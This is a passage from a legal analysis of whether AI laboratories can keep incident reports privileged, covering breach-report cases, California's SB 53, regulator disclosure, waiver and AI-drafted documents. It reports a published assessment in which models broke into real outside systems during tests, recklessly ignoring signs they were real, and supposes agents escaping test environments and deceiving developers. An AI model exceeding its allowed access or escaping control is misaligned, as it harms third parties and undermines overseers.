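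The First Circuit has since adopted a stricter rule. In *United States v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries* (2009), the majority asked whether the documents were "prepared for use in possible litigation", a test that a dissenting judge considered even narrower than the Fifth Circuit's. The Ninth Circuit uses the "because of" test.

### Two data-breach reports that stayed secret

No court appears to have applied the test to an AI incident report. The nearest precedents concern data breaches. The breached company typically hires a security firm to find out how the hackers got in, and customers or banks then sue and ask for the firm's report.

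After hackers stole customers' data from Target, the retailer ran two investigations. A team from Verizon investigated for the credit card brands, and Target gave that team's report to the banks that were suing it. Target's outside lawyers hired a second Verizon team, and Target set up an internal task force to keep its lawyers informed. The two Verizon teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

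The banks argued that Target would have had to investigate the breach even without a lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes (2015), in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, read a sample of the disputed documents and upheld most of Target's claims. He accepted that the task force had worked to inform the lawyers, not to repair the breach. He also found that the banks had no substantial need for its emails, because the other Verizon report and forensic images of Target's systems could show them what happened. He ordered Target to hand over emails in which its chief executive had updated the board, because they discussed only business matters.

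Experian, the credit reporting company, had less evidence of two separate investigations. In September 2015 it discovered a breach and hired the law firm Jones Day, which hired the security firm Mandiant. Experian announced the breach on October 1, and the first plaintiff sued the next day. Mandiant gave its report to Jones Day, which passed it to Experian's in-house lawyers.

In *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs pointed out that Experian had a legal duty to investigate breaches and a contractual duty to its client T-Mobile. Judge Andrew Guilford (2017) agreed but still protected the report. He reasoned that if Experian had wanted the report mainly to fix its systems, it would have given its incident response team the full version, which it did not do. T-Mobile's lawyers received a redacted copy, but under an agreement to cooperate in defending against lawsuits.

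Guilford limited the ruling. He did not protect a report that Mandiant had written for Experian in 2013, or any work on the new breach before Experian hired Jones Day. The plaintiffs could also obtain the server images that Mandiant had examined and pay their own expert to study them.

### Three that did not

Capital One had signed a contract with Mandiant years before its 2019 breach, and in January 2019 it agreed on a statement of work covering incident response and a final report, which it paid for from a budget labeled "business critical". When Capital One confirmed the breach in July, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three firms signed a letter under which Mandiant would provide the same services on the same payment terms but report to the lawyers. Capital One paid Mandiant from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabeled the payments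 from that budget as legal expenses.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give the plaintiffs Mandiant's report on the breach. The judge accepted that Capital One had expected lawsuits. But the company had already contracted to receive the same information from Mandiant, and it could not show that the lawyers' involvement had changed what Mandiant wrote. The report also went to Capital One's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the company's accountant, which was further evidence that Capital One needed it for business and regulatory reasons. Capital One's own staff had written a separate report, but it was short and somewhat conclusory, and nothing suggested that it resembled what Mandiant would have produced without the lawyers.

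In 2017, hackers broke into the network of Clark Hill, a law firm, and spread confidential information about a client, Guo Wengui, who sued. The firm said it had copied Target's approach, with its usual security contractor, eSentire, investigating for business purposes and its outside lawyers hiring the consultants Duff & Phelps to help them prepare for litigation.

In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg found little evidence of the first investigation, by eSentire. The company seemed to have stopped work just as Duff & Phelps arrived, two days into the attack, and there was no sign that it had produced findings. Clark Hill had also refused to answer Guo's written questions because, it said, everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. This implied that there had been only one investigation. The firm's IT staff, members of its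 leadership and the FBI had seen the Duff & Phelps report, which included pages of advice on improving security.

Boasberg rejected attorney-client privilege as well. The privilege can cover an expert who helps a lawyer understand a client's information, much as a translator would, but he concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted advice on cybersecurity.

In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to produce a security firm's report, partly because of its own executive's testimony. Rutter's received two security alerts on May 29, 2019, and hired lawyers the same day to advise on whether it had to notify anyone. The lawyers hired the security firm, Kroll, a day later, but Rutter's paid Kroll directly and received its report. The contract required Kroll to find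 out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. The executive who signed it testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits, and Rutter's conceded that Kroll would have done the work even without the prospect of one. The magistrate judge required litigation to be the primary motive for the report, which is a stricter test than Leval's, but Rutter's would probably have lost under either.

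| Company | Contract and payment | Who received the report | Separate report for the business | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Lawyers engaged their own Verizon team | Target's lawyers | Yes, from another Verizon team | Mostly |
| Experian | Lawyers hired Mandiant after the breach | Experian's lawyers, and T-Mobile's in redacted form | The judge did not identify one | Yes |
| Capital One | Same services as in an earlier contract, paid from the retainer and cybersecurity budget | Lawyers, board, about 50 employees, four regulators, accountant | Only a short internal one | No |
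| Clark Hill | Lawyers hired Duff & Phelps | Lawyers, firm leadership, IT staff, FBI | None that the judge could find | No |
| Rutter's | Lawyers hired Kroll, but the company paid | The company | The order mentions none | No |

The companies that won could show that the people repairing the system had not relied on the lawyers' report. Hiring the security firm through lawyers is clearly not enough, since all five companies did that. None of the rulings depended only on payment.

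### Rulings since 2021

Experian's victory offers AI laboratories in California limited reassurance, because in December 2023 a federal judge in Washington State, which is also in the Ninth Circuit, refused to protect a breach report in *Leonard v. McMenamins*. The judge distinguished the Target case because Target had run two investigations, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. Solara Medical Supplies, which also ran two investigations, kept both privilege and work-product protection, according to an article in the legal journal *The Circuit Rider*.

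*Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post on DataBreaches.net, summarizes advice from two Greenberg Traurig lawyers that companies should assume privilege will not cover their communications with a forensic firm. The Sixth Circuit was more generous that year in *FirstEnergy*, where it treated the power company's investigations as both privileged and work product, but that company was already in serious legal trouble.

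Recent Australian decisions concern reports more like those that AI developers may write. Australian law protects a report only if its dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation. After a 2022 data breach, the telecommunications company Optus publicly announced that Deloitte would conduct an independent review. In 2024 an appeals court held that Optus had not proved that the review's dominant purpose was legal.

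Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes how the health insurer Medibank, whose breach the same year affected millions of customers, also claimed privilege for reports by Deloitte. A judge rejected the claim in 2025, partly because Medibank had also wanted the reports to reassure the public and satisfy its financial regulator. An AI company that promises the public an independent review after an incident would create the same kind of evidence against its own privilege claim.

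### Do AI laws weaken the protection?

SB 53 gives plaintiffs a new argument that incident reports are not protected. The California statute requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a root-cause analysis after every such incident. An agent then escapes and damages another company's systems, and the developer's lawyers commission a report on the cause. The other company could argue that the framework is like Capital One's statement of work, because the developer had committed to produce the report before anyone thought of suing.

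The argument is stronger than it was against Capital One for two reasons. The plaintiff would not need to obtain a confidential contract, because the framework is on the developer's website. The developer also could not easily say that it would have skipped the analysis if no lawsuit had been likely, since that would amount to admitting it would have broken the law.

Other reporting rules add to the problem. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root cause analysis from its signatories. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If an escape during an internal test led to a new assessment, the developer would probably have to summarize that assessment whether or not anyone sued.

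The Seventh Circuit once protected documents that a party had prepared for compulsory campaign finance filings, because the party knew when preparing them that litigation was imminent. In a footnote to *Adlman*, Leval declined to endorse that result, since the party had arguably prepared the documents because of the filing requirement and not because of litigation. In the *Rutter's* case, an executive had declared that Kroll's report might have been unnecessary without the threat of litigation or the legal duty to notify people affected. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania gave this no weight, because a duty to notify is not litigation. On that view, writing a report to find out whether SB 53 requires notification does not by itself make the report work product, although attorney-client privilege might cover it as part of a request for legal advice.

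Developers have some good answers, because a duty to investigate does not automatically defeat a claim to protection. Guilford protected Mandiant's report although Experian had to investigate by law and by contract. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena (Mark Torf)* (2004). A company under investigation for mishandling waste had hired an environmental consultant through its lawyer, and his work also helped the company meet the Environmental Protection Agency's demands. The court protected his documents because the litigation and compliance purposes were too closely connected to separate.

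The wording of SB 53 also helps developers. The act requires a framework to describe how a developer approaches its response to incidents, but it does not require that response to include a written analysis of the cause. A company whose framework promises only to contain an incident and review its safeguards can more easily argue that its lawyers' report went beyond what it was obliged to do. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

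A developer can more easily show that it expected litigation when someone has suffered a loss. If a model only deceived its developer in a way reportable under SB 53, there may be no obvious plaintiff. The developer could cite the risk that the Attorney General would seek a penalty, but this argument would be weak if it had reported on time and had no reason to expect a dispute.

### One incident, two investigations

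A single report that has to satisfy the framework, the regulator and the lawyers will probably not be protected in most American courts. But a company can run two investigations of the same incident, as Target did. Even Capital One protected one of its reports. According to Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege*, its legal department asked the accounting firm PwC for an expert opinion after people had filed more than 60 lawsuits. PwC had no earlier contract to do that work, and the court refused to make Capital One produce PwC's report.

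AI laws could make a report by a developer's lawyers easier to protect. If the law requires the developer to write a thorough safety report and the developer does so, the lawyers' report is plainly a different document with a different purpose. The plaintiff also has less need for the lawyers' report, because the safety report already explains what happened.

The two reports would have to differ in substance. At an AI laboratory, the safety report could cover the agent's actions, the failed safeguards and the repairs, and the company could use it when reporting to regulators. The lawyers' report might assess whether the precautions met the standard a court would apply, or how much of the other company's loss the agent caused. When Capital One complained that the ruling against it was unworkable, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia suggested using different contractors,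 instructions or teams.

A laboratory may find it difficult to use separate teams for the two investigations. Target was able to hire two groups from Verizon, but only a few people at a laboratory may understand a new model well enough to explain why it escaped, and both investigations will need them. The lawyers and the safety team can interview the same engineers, but if those engineers write both reports, the second will probably repeat the first, and a judge could treat them as one investigation.

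Putting everything important in the lawyers' report and leaving the safety report nearly empty is unlikely to protect the lawyers' report in court, as Capital One's thin internal report and eSentire's missing findings show. It could also be unlawful under SB 53, which prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. A developer that had promised a root-cause analysis and written two uninformative paragraphs could not safely claim to have kept the promise.

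Even a protected report may have to be disclosed if the plaintiff cannot reconstruct the facts without it. In the Experian case, an expert could examine the same server images that Mandiant had. An expert in an AI case could read the agent's logs, but might need the model itself to find out why the agent behaved as it did. If the developer has since retrained or retired that version, the tests its lawyers commissioned may be the only ones available. A court could then order the developer to disclose the test results as factual material that the plaintiff substantially needs, but let it withhold the lawyers' views on what the results mean for the case.

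The early records of an incident are the least likely to qualify for litigation protection. If an AI agent escapes, engineers will exchange messages about it before anyone calls a lawyer, and they will write those messages to stop the agent rather than to prepare for litigation.

### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Some companies have asked for a separate privilege for candid reviews of their own failures, whether or not litigation is likely. This privilege originated in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a patient's estate sued a hospital and sought records of staff meetings about his death. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., denied the request, reasoning that doctors would not discuss mistakes frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice case. Supporters later extended the idea beyond medicine under the name "self-critical analysis".

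In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of meetings that his ship's safety committee had held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit assumed that a self-critical analysis privilege might exist, but held that it would not cover routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that shipowners already have strong reasons to hold these reviews, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits, so the risk of disclosure is unlikely to stop them. It also noted that people do not usually expect such reviews to stay confidential.

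At an AI laboratory, the equivalent documents are the evaluations and risk reviews that staff complete before an incident. Plaintiffs will want these most, because they could show that the company knew about a weakness. *Dowling* strongly suggests that they are not privileged in the Ninth Circuit. The court did not decide there whether the privilege could protect a review conducted after an accident, but in 2000 it observed that it had never recognized the privilege.

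California's courts are no more helpful. A state appeals court rejected the privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), because only the legislature can create new privileges in California. The state's work-product protection is broader and can apply even when a lawyer was not expecting litigation. But it covers only the work of lawyers and the people who assist them, so it would not cover a review that a safety team conducted for its own purposes.

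SB 53 also weakens the policy argument for the privilege. A hospital could once plausibly say that its doctors would stop meeting without it, but a large developer must comply with its framework, so it cannot lawfully abandon the reviews that the framework promises. Its engineers could still write less candidly, which is a reason for a legislature to consider protecting these reviews.

### Findings that laboratories publish

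Laboratories sometimes publish their own analyses of incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

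Anthropic could not claim work-product protection for the published analysis. Publication may help the company resist demands for other material, because opponents who already have an account of what happened will find it harder to show substantial need. It could also hurt the company's work-product claims after a later incident. A plaintiff could cite the analysis as evidence that Anthropic studies serious failures as part of its ordinary safety work, and would therefore have written a similar report without a request from its lawyers.

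## Whether reporting to a regulator gives up privilege

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory's test environment and damages another company's servers. The laboratory's outside lawyers interview the engineers and write a privileged report on what went wrong. State law also requires the laboratory to report the incident. When the other company sues, it will probably argue that the laboratory waived privilege by telling the government what happened.

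The strength of that argument depends on what the laboratory sent:

- If it sent facts, such as the time at which the agent reached the internet, it waived nothing, because privilege never covered them.
- If it sent a conclusion that its lawyers had helped it reach, such as that a configuration error caused the escape, it normally waived nothing either. That changes if it describes what the lawyers said or uses their findings to defend itself.
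- If it sent the lawyers' report, or a substantial part of it, most American courts would let the other company have that material too.

### What a short filing reveals

California's SB 53 requires an incident report to contain only four brief items, including a "short and plain statement" of the incident and the reasons it qualifies for reporting. New York's similar RAISE Act requires the report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

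None of this requires the laboratory to reveal what anyone told a lawyer. The reasons it gives come closest to doing so, because a lawyer probably advised on them. But the filing states the company's position without the advice behind it, which may have included doubts.

Under section 912 of California's Evidence Code, a company waives privilege over a communication if it discloses "a significant part" of it without coercion. The California Supreme Court read this narrowly in a 1990 case involving the Public Utilities Commission. A gas company had told the commission that the company's lawyers had reviewed a contract. The court found no waiver, because the company had neither revealed a significant part of their advice nor relied on it to justify its conduct.

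A laboratory that puts privileged material in such a filing has therefore chosen to do so, and would struggle to argue later that the state had forced it. The main danger is that an employee rushing to file within 72 hours might paste a paragraph from a lawyer's email into the form. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have to write more, including a root cause analysis, but their engineers can base that analysis on logs and their own knowledge without quoting the lawyers.

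### OpenAI's explanation for deleting two datasets

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows that a short factual explanation can cause a lot of trouble. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, and OpenAI built two datasets from them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted them "due to their non-use".

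In January 2025 the authors questioned Michael Trinh, one of OpenAI's in-house lawyers. He testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer any more questions about it. OpenAI later tried to withdraw the March 2024 letter, and then maintained that it had no non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI had waived privilege. First, it had disclosed a reason for the deletion, and that reason was privileged if, as OpenAI maintained, every reason was. Second, it had made a "moving target" of its privilege claims. Third, it had put its own good faith at issue by denying that it had infringed copyright willfully. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) quotes her offer to let OpenAI keep its privilege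 if it gave up both its good faith defense and any factual arguments against willfulness.

According to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, the order covered all of the company's 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion and all internal references to Library Genesis, and it required in-house lawyers to testify. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Wang thought the messages would probably help to show willfulness. A finding of willfulness increases damages.

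Stein set the order aside on February 6, 2026. He found that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had been clumsy but consistent, since it had always claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers. On good faith, he held that a company puts its legal advice at issue when it claims to have believed its conduct was lawful, but not when it merely denies an accusation that the other side must prove. OpenAI had promised not to offer evidence of what it believed about the law, and it could still use ordinary facts to contest willfulness.

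A laboratory that has to explain an incident within 72 hours may get the cause wrong. Under Stein's ruling, correcting the explanation should not waive privilege, as long as the laboratory claims privilege only for its communications with lawyers and not for the cause itself.

Defending the report in court puts privilege at greater risk. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that relied on this exception and said its lawyers had checked the statement would put their advice at issue. So would a developer that explained a late report by saying its lawyers had thought the incident did not have to be reported.

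California courts apply the same principle to internal investigations. Proskauer's *Paknad v. Superior Court* (2026) describes a dispute in which an employer had redacted its lawyer's impressions and conclusions. A state appeals court said that a party waives both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection when it "elects to defend itself by putting otherwise privileged information at issue". If a laboratory told a court that an outside law firm had cleared its engineers, it would therefore probably have to produce the firm's findings.

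In a later round of the KBR case, the company noted in a footnote that it reports wrongdoing to the government when an investigation finds reasonable evidence of it, and that it had investigated Harry Barko's allegations and reported nothing. The trial judge thought KBR was using the investigation to suggest its innocence. In 2015, the D.C. Circuit found that KBR had not waived privilege, because it had neither stated what the investigation found nor asked for a ruling based on it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory does not waive privilege merely by investigating an incident and deciding that it need not report the incident.

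### How far a waiver spreads

When a laboratory does hand over a privileged document, it may also lose protection for other documents on the same subject. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 2008, limits this "subject matter waiver". It applies to disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. If such a disclosure waives protection, the waiver reaches undisclosed material only when three conditions hold:

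- The waiver was intentional.
- The disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject.
- Fairness requires a court to consider them together.

If the laboratory gives the SEC its lawyers' notes of one engineer's interview, it will probably lose protection for those notes but keep it for the notes of 20 other interviews. It could lose protection for the others too if it picked the most flattering interview and then used it in the lawsuit. The committee that drafted the rule reserved the wider waiver for parties who use protected information in a selective, misleading and unfair way.

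Under Rule 502, a company also keeps privilege over material it discloses to a federal agency by accident if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it.

These protections do not clearly cover AI incident reports, because the EU's AI Office, Cal OES and whichever state authority receives New York's reports are not federal agencies. The rule has a separate provision for disclosures in a "state proceeding", but a routine filing probably does not count as one. A privileged paragraph in an SB 53 report is therefore less certain to be protected against a wider waiver than the same paragraph in a letter to the SEC.

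A court would have to use state waiver law or federal common law, depending on the claim. In California, Section 912 applies waiver to the particular communication disclosed, which should limit how much privilege is lost. The state's Supreme Court also held in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016) that a city had not waived privilege by mistakenly releasing documents in response to a public records request. A federal judge applying common law might borrow Rule 502's fairness test but would not have to.

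The rule also lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with a case before it does not waive privilege, and that order binds people outside the case too. But there is usually no case three days after an incident. A private agreement with a regulator binds only those who sign it, so others could still argue that the disclosure waived privilege.

McGinn and Yankov (2016) also note in *Guarding Against Privilege Waiver in Federal Investigations* that Rule 502 governs waiver in federal and state proceedings but does not settle what the agency that received the document may do with it in its own investigation. The company should therefore agree on terms in writing before disclosing the document. National Law Review's *Company Wins Rule 502 Privilege Battle* describes a Fourth Circuit decision that shows the value of well-written agreements, several of which the company had signed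 before its employees shared information with federal investigators.

### Selective waiver

A laboratory might want to show its lawyers' report to a regulator but withhold it from a company that is suing it. Lawyers call this selective waiver. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes an apparent dilemma for companies, which risk losing the privilege against private plaintiffs if they share privileged material to cooperate with the government.

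In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the Eighth Circuit held that a company that had given a privileged report to the SEC could still withhold it from a private plaintiff. Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had bribed its customers' purchasing agents, and it gave the firm's report to the SEC in response to a subpoena. One of those customers then sued and asked for the report. The court found only a limited waiver because the SEC's investigation was separate and not public. It also feared that a stricter rule might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate themselves.

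The Second Circuit was more cautious in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993). Lawyers for an investment fund had voluntarily sent the SEC a memo about possible manipulation of the Treasury market. The court held that giving the memo to an adversary waived work-product protection. But it declined to make this an absolute rule, saying that protection might survive if the company and the agency share a legal interest or have agreed to keep the material confidential.

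Qwest, a telephone company, gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of protected material under confidentiality agreements that let both agencies use it widely in their own work. In 2006 the Tenth Circuit refused on that record to create a selective waiver rule, which would have let Qwest keep its protections against other parties, and shareholders obtained the documents.

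The Ninth Circuit rejected selective waiver altogether in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, represented the heirs of Superman's creators. A lawyer who had briefly worked for one of his companies copied some of his files and sent them to D.C. Comics, the heirs' opponent. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and to issue a grand jury subpoena for the files. They promised in a letter not to share the files with private parties unless a law or court order required it, and he then gave them the unredacted files.

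O'Scannlain (2012), in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation*, ruled that D.C. Comics could also obtain documents already given to the government. He reasoned that privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, while selective waiver only encourages them to speak to the government. A confidentiality agreement signed after the client got the legal advice cannot have made the client more candid. He also saw no sign that companies had stopped hiring investigators or cooperating with the government in the many circuits without selective waiver. By his count, nine other circuits had rejected selective waiver and only the Eighth had accepted it.

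The best argument for letting companies keep privilege when they report to a regulator is that cooperation makes investigations faster and cheaper. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2006) accepted this argument in a draft of Rule 502. The draft would have let companies disclose privileged material to federal agencies without waiving privilege against private parties, whether or not the agency promised confidentiality. The committee put the clause in brackets because it had not decided whether to recommend it, and the final rule omits it. For disclosures to state agencies, the draft left the matter to state law.

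Some statutes provide that reporting to a particular regulator does not waive privilege. Without such a statute, a laboratory facing a lawsuit in California or New York should assume that plaintiffs can obtain a privileged report it sent to an agency.

Work-product protection is somewhat harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026), in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, note that disclosure ends it only if the material goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. A laboratory could argue that Cal OES is not an adversary because it collects incident reports but cannot sue over them. However, Cal OES may share reports with the Attorney General, who can sue, and this weakens the argument.

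### Voluntary and compelled disclosure

Two California appeals courts reached opposite results on whether companies that gave their lawyers' findings to federal investigators could still withhold them from private plaintiffs.

In April 1999 the drug distributor McKesson announced that a subsidiary had recorded revenue improperly. Its outside lawyers interviewed 37 current and former employees. McKesson offered the resulting report and interview memos to the SEC and federal prosecutors, who agreed to keep them confidential unless their work required disclosure. Investors suing McKesson asked for the same documents.

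Kay (2004), in *McKesson HBOC, Inc. v. Superior Court*, held that McKesson had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. McKesson had hired the lawyers to advise and defend it, and neither task required giving their work to the government. He compared McKesson to a defendant who shows a document to one plaintiff and refuses to show it to another. He also noted that the agencies had promised confidentiality only to get the documents, so the agreements did not show that the agencies had their own interest in secrecy. He saw some merit in the argument that protection would encourage cooperation, but left that choice to the legislature.

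The second case, the California Court of Appeal's *Regents v. Super. Ct* (2008), concerned energy companies accused of inflating natural gas prices. They too had given their lawyers' findings to federal investigators. At the time, the Justice Department considered a company's willingness to waive privilege when deciding whether to indict it. The companies filed sworn statements that they had feared severe consequences if they refused, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence.

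The court held that they had not waived privilege, because section 912 applies only to disclosures made "without coercion". It considered the government's threat more powerful than a court order, because a company can challenge a court order without penalty. The law required only "reasonable steps" to protect the documents, and resisting would not have been reasonable. *McKesson* did not control because no party in that case had raised coercion.

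Federal courts find waiver more readily. McGuireWoods' *Courts Continue to Debate the Waiver Effect of Disclosing Protected Documents* (2008) contrasts *Regents* with a federal ruling a few weeks earlier that Deutsche Bank had waived both protections by giving documents to the government. In the Superman case, Toberoff argued that the subpoena had compelled him to disclose the documents. The Ninth Circuit held that a subpoena does not make disclosure involuntary without a threat of contempt, and noted that he had not tried to redact the documents.

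| Case | Pressure to disclose | Promise of confidentiality | Did protection survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversified* (8th Cir. 1978) | SEC subpoena | The court did not rely on one | Yes |
| *Steinhardt* (2d Cir. 1993) | SEC investigation | None | No |
| *McKesson* (California, 2004) | Federal investigation, but no claim of coercion | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| *Qwest* (10th Cir. 2006) | Federal investigations | Yes, with wide exceptions | No |
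| *Regents* (California, 2008) | Threat of indictment | Yes, for all but one company | Yes |
| *Pacific Pictures* (9th Cir. 2012) | Subpoena that the discloser had requested | A letter, with exceptions | No |

A laboratory that volunteered its lawyers' report to Cal OES would have waived privilege, as McKesson did. One that gave the report to the Attorney General after a credible threat to shut down its main model would have a much stronger argument that it kept the privilege, at least in a California court hearing a state-law claim. Whether the dispute would reach state or federal court, a laboratory under that kind of pressure should object in writing, redact what it can and ask for an order before it complies.

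Objecting also makes sense in Brussels. If the AI Office demanded an in-house lawyer's memo that EU law does not protect, a laboratory that objected and lost could argue that it had not disclosed the memo voluntarily. An American court would probably accept this because the laboratory, unlike Toberoff, had objected. A laboratory that attached the memo to its report without objecting would have little basis for the argument.

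### Who can waive

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the commission was investigating a bankrupt commodities broker and questioned the firm's former lawyer, who refused to answer some questions, citing privilege. The bankruptcy trustee waived the privilege, and a former director objected. The Supreme Court sided with the trustee, holding that a company's officers and directors normally decide whether to waive its privilege and that this power passes to new managers when they take control.

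An engineer who confesses a mistake to the laboratory's lawyers depends on whoever later runs the laboratory to keep the confession confidential. If another company buys the laboratory, the new managers can give the confession to prosecutors.

It also follows that an engineer who takes the lawyers' report to the Attorney General without permission does not waive the company's privilege. But the company must act once it finds out. In *United States v. De la Jara* (1992), federal agents searching a man's business seized a letter from his lawyer. He did nothing to recover it for six months, and the Ninth Circuit held that he had lost the privilege. So a laboratory should promptly demand the return of its papers and object to their use. Even then it could still lose the privilege, because O'Scannlain cited a treatise that includes theft from a lawyer's office among the ways to lose privilege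 without the client's express consent.

The engineer also takes a risk, because California Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of attorney-client communications. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53's protection for disclosing "information" covers a lawyer's memo. The engineer can avoid the problem by telling the Attorney General what happened without handing over the lawyers' papers.

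If someone the company has authorized to file its incident reports deliberately attaches the lawyers' report, a court will probably treat that as the company's own act, because the person discloses on the company's behalf.

### Findings drafted with a public AI tool

A laboratory can also damage its privilege before it reports anything if its staff use a public chatbot to work out what went wrong. In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive of the financial company GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defenses, and later gave them to his lawyers, who had not asked him to write them. FBI agents found about 31 of the reports when they searched his home.

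Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that the government could read documents Heppner had written using Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and under its privacy policy Anthropic could disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But because they had not told him to use it, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving it. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward could not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because he had written them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had waived privilege over it.

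Rakoff did not look closely at how confidential the conversations were. Mukhi and colleagues note that he did not consider whether Heppner had opted out of letting Anthropic train on his data, or whether anyone there would have read it. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association, nevertheless defends the decision.

In the same month, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. He treated them as work product because they recorded her own thinking about the case. He found that using ChatGPT did not waive that protection, since AI programs "are tools, not persons" and she had not disclosed anything to an adversary.

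The rulings differ partly because Warner, unlike Heppner, was acting as her own lawyer. Heppner's case was also criminal. In civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers material that a party prepares for itself in anticipation of litigation, so an engineer's draft might be more likely to be protected there than Rakoff's reasoning suggests.

If an engineer asked a public chatbot to analyze an escape before any lawyer was involved, attorney-client privilege would not cover the conversation, and work-product protection probably wouldn't either. Pasting in the lawyers' questions could forfeit any protection those questions had. The result might change if the lawyers had told the engineer to use the tool, because Rakoff suggested that Claude might then count as the lawyers' agent.

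AI laboratories have an advantage here because their staff can use the company's own models on its own servers, so the conversation never leaves the company. Mukhi and colleagues expect courts to treat closed systems differently from public ones. But keeping a conversation confidential does not make it legal advice. If the engineer was only trying to fix the test environment, the other company could demand the laboratory's record of every prompt and answer.

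## Laws that limit how a report may be used

Some statutes that oblige companies to report incidents also restrict what other people may do with the reports. Such a rule is a reporting shield. A complete shield would have five clauses:

- A secrecy clause keeps the report from the public.
- A no-waiver clause lets the company keep any legal privilege over what it submits.
- An evidence clause keeps the report out of lawsuits.
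- An enforcement clause stops regulators from punishing the company on the basis of its own report.
- A no-admission clause lets the company report an incident without conceding fault.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has all of these except a no-admission clause. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report substantial cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Those duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) that a reportable incident still had no settled definition, four years after Congress passed the act. CIRCIA's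 protections are a useful drafting model, but courts have had little chance to test them.

### Secrecy and privilege

Anyone can ask a U.S. federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Congress can exempt a type of record by statute, but since 2009 any new exemption has had to cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) does this, and it also exempts reports from state and local records laws. A secrecy clause binds the agency that holds the report, so someone suing the company can still ask the company for its own copy unless the law also protects the report from use in lawsuits.

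The best example of a no-waiver clause comes from banking. Examiners routinely read a bank's confidential files, which can include memos from its lawyers. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to a federal, state or foreign supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. Congress gave banks the selective waiver that most courts refuse to recognize. An AI laboratory that showed the same privileged memo to Cal OES and the EU's AI Office would have no such protection.

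A no-waiver clause does not create a privilege, so a litigant who could obtain an engineer's log before the company reported an incident can still obtain it afterwards.

### Evidence in lawsuits

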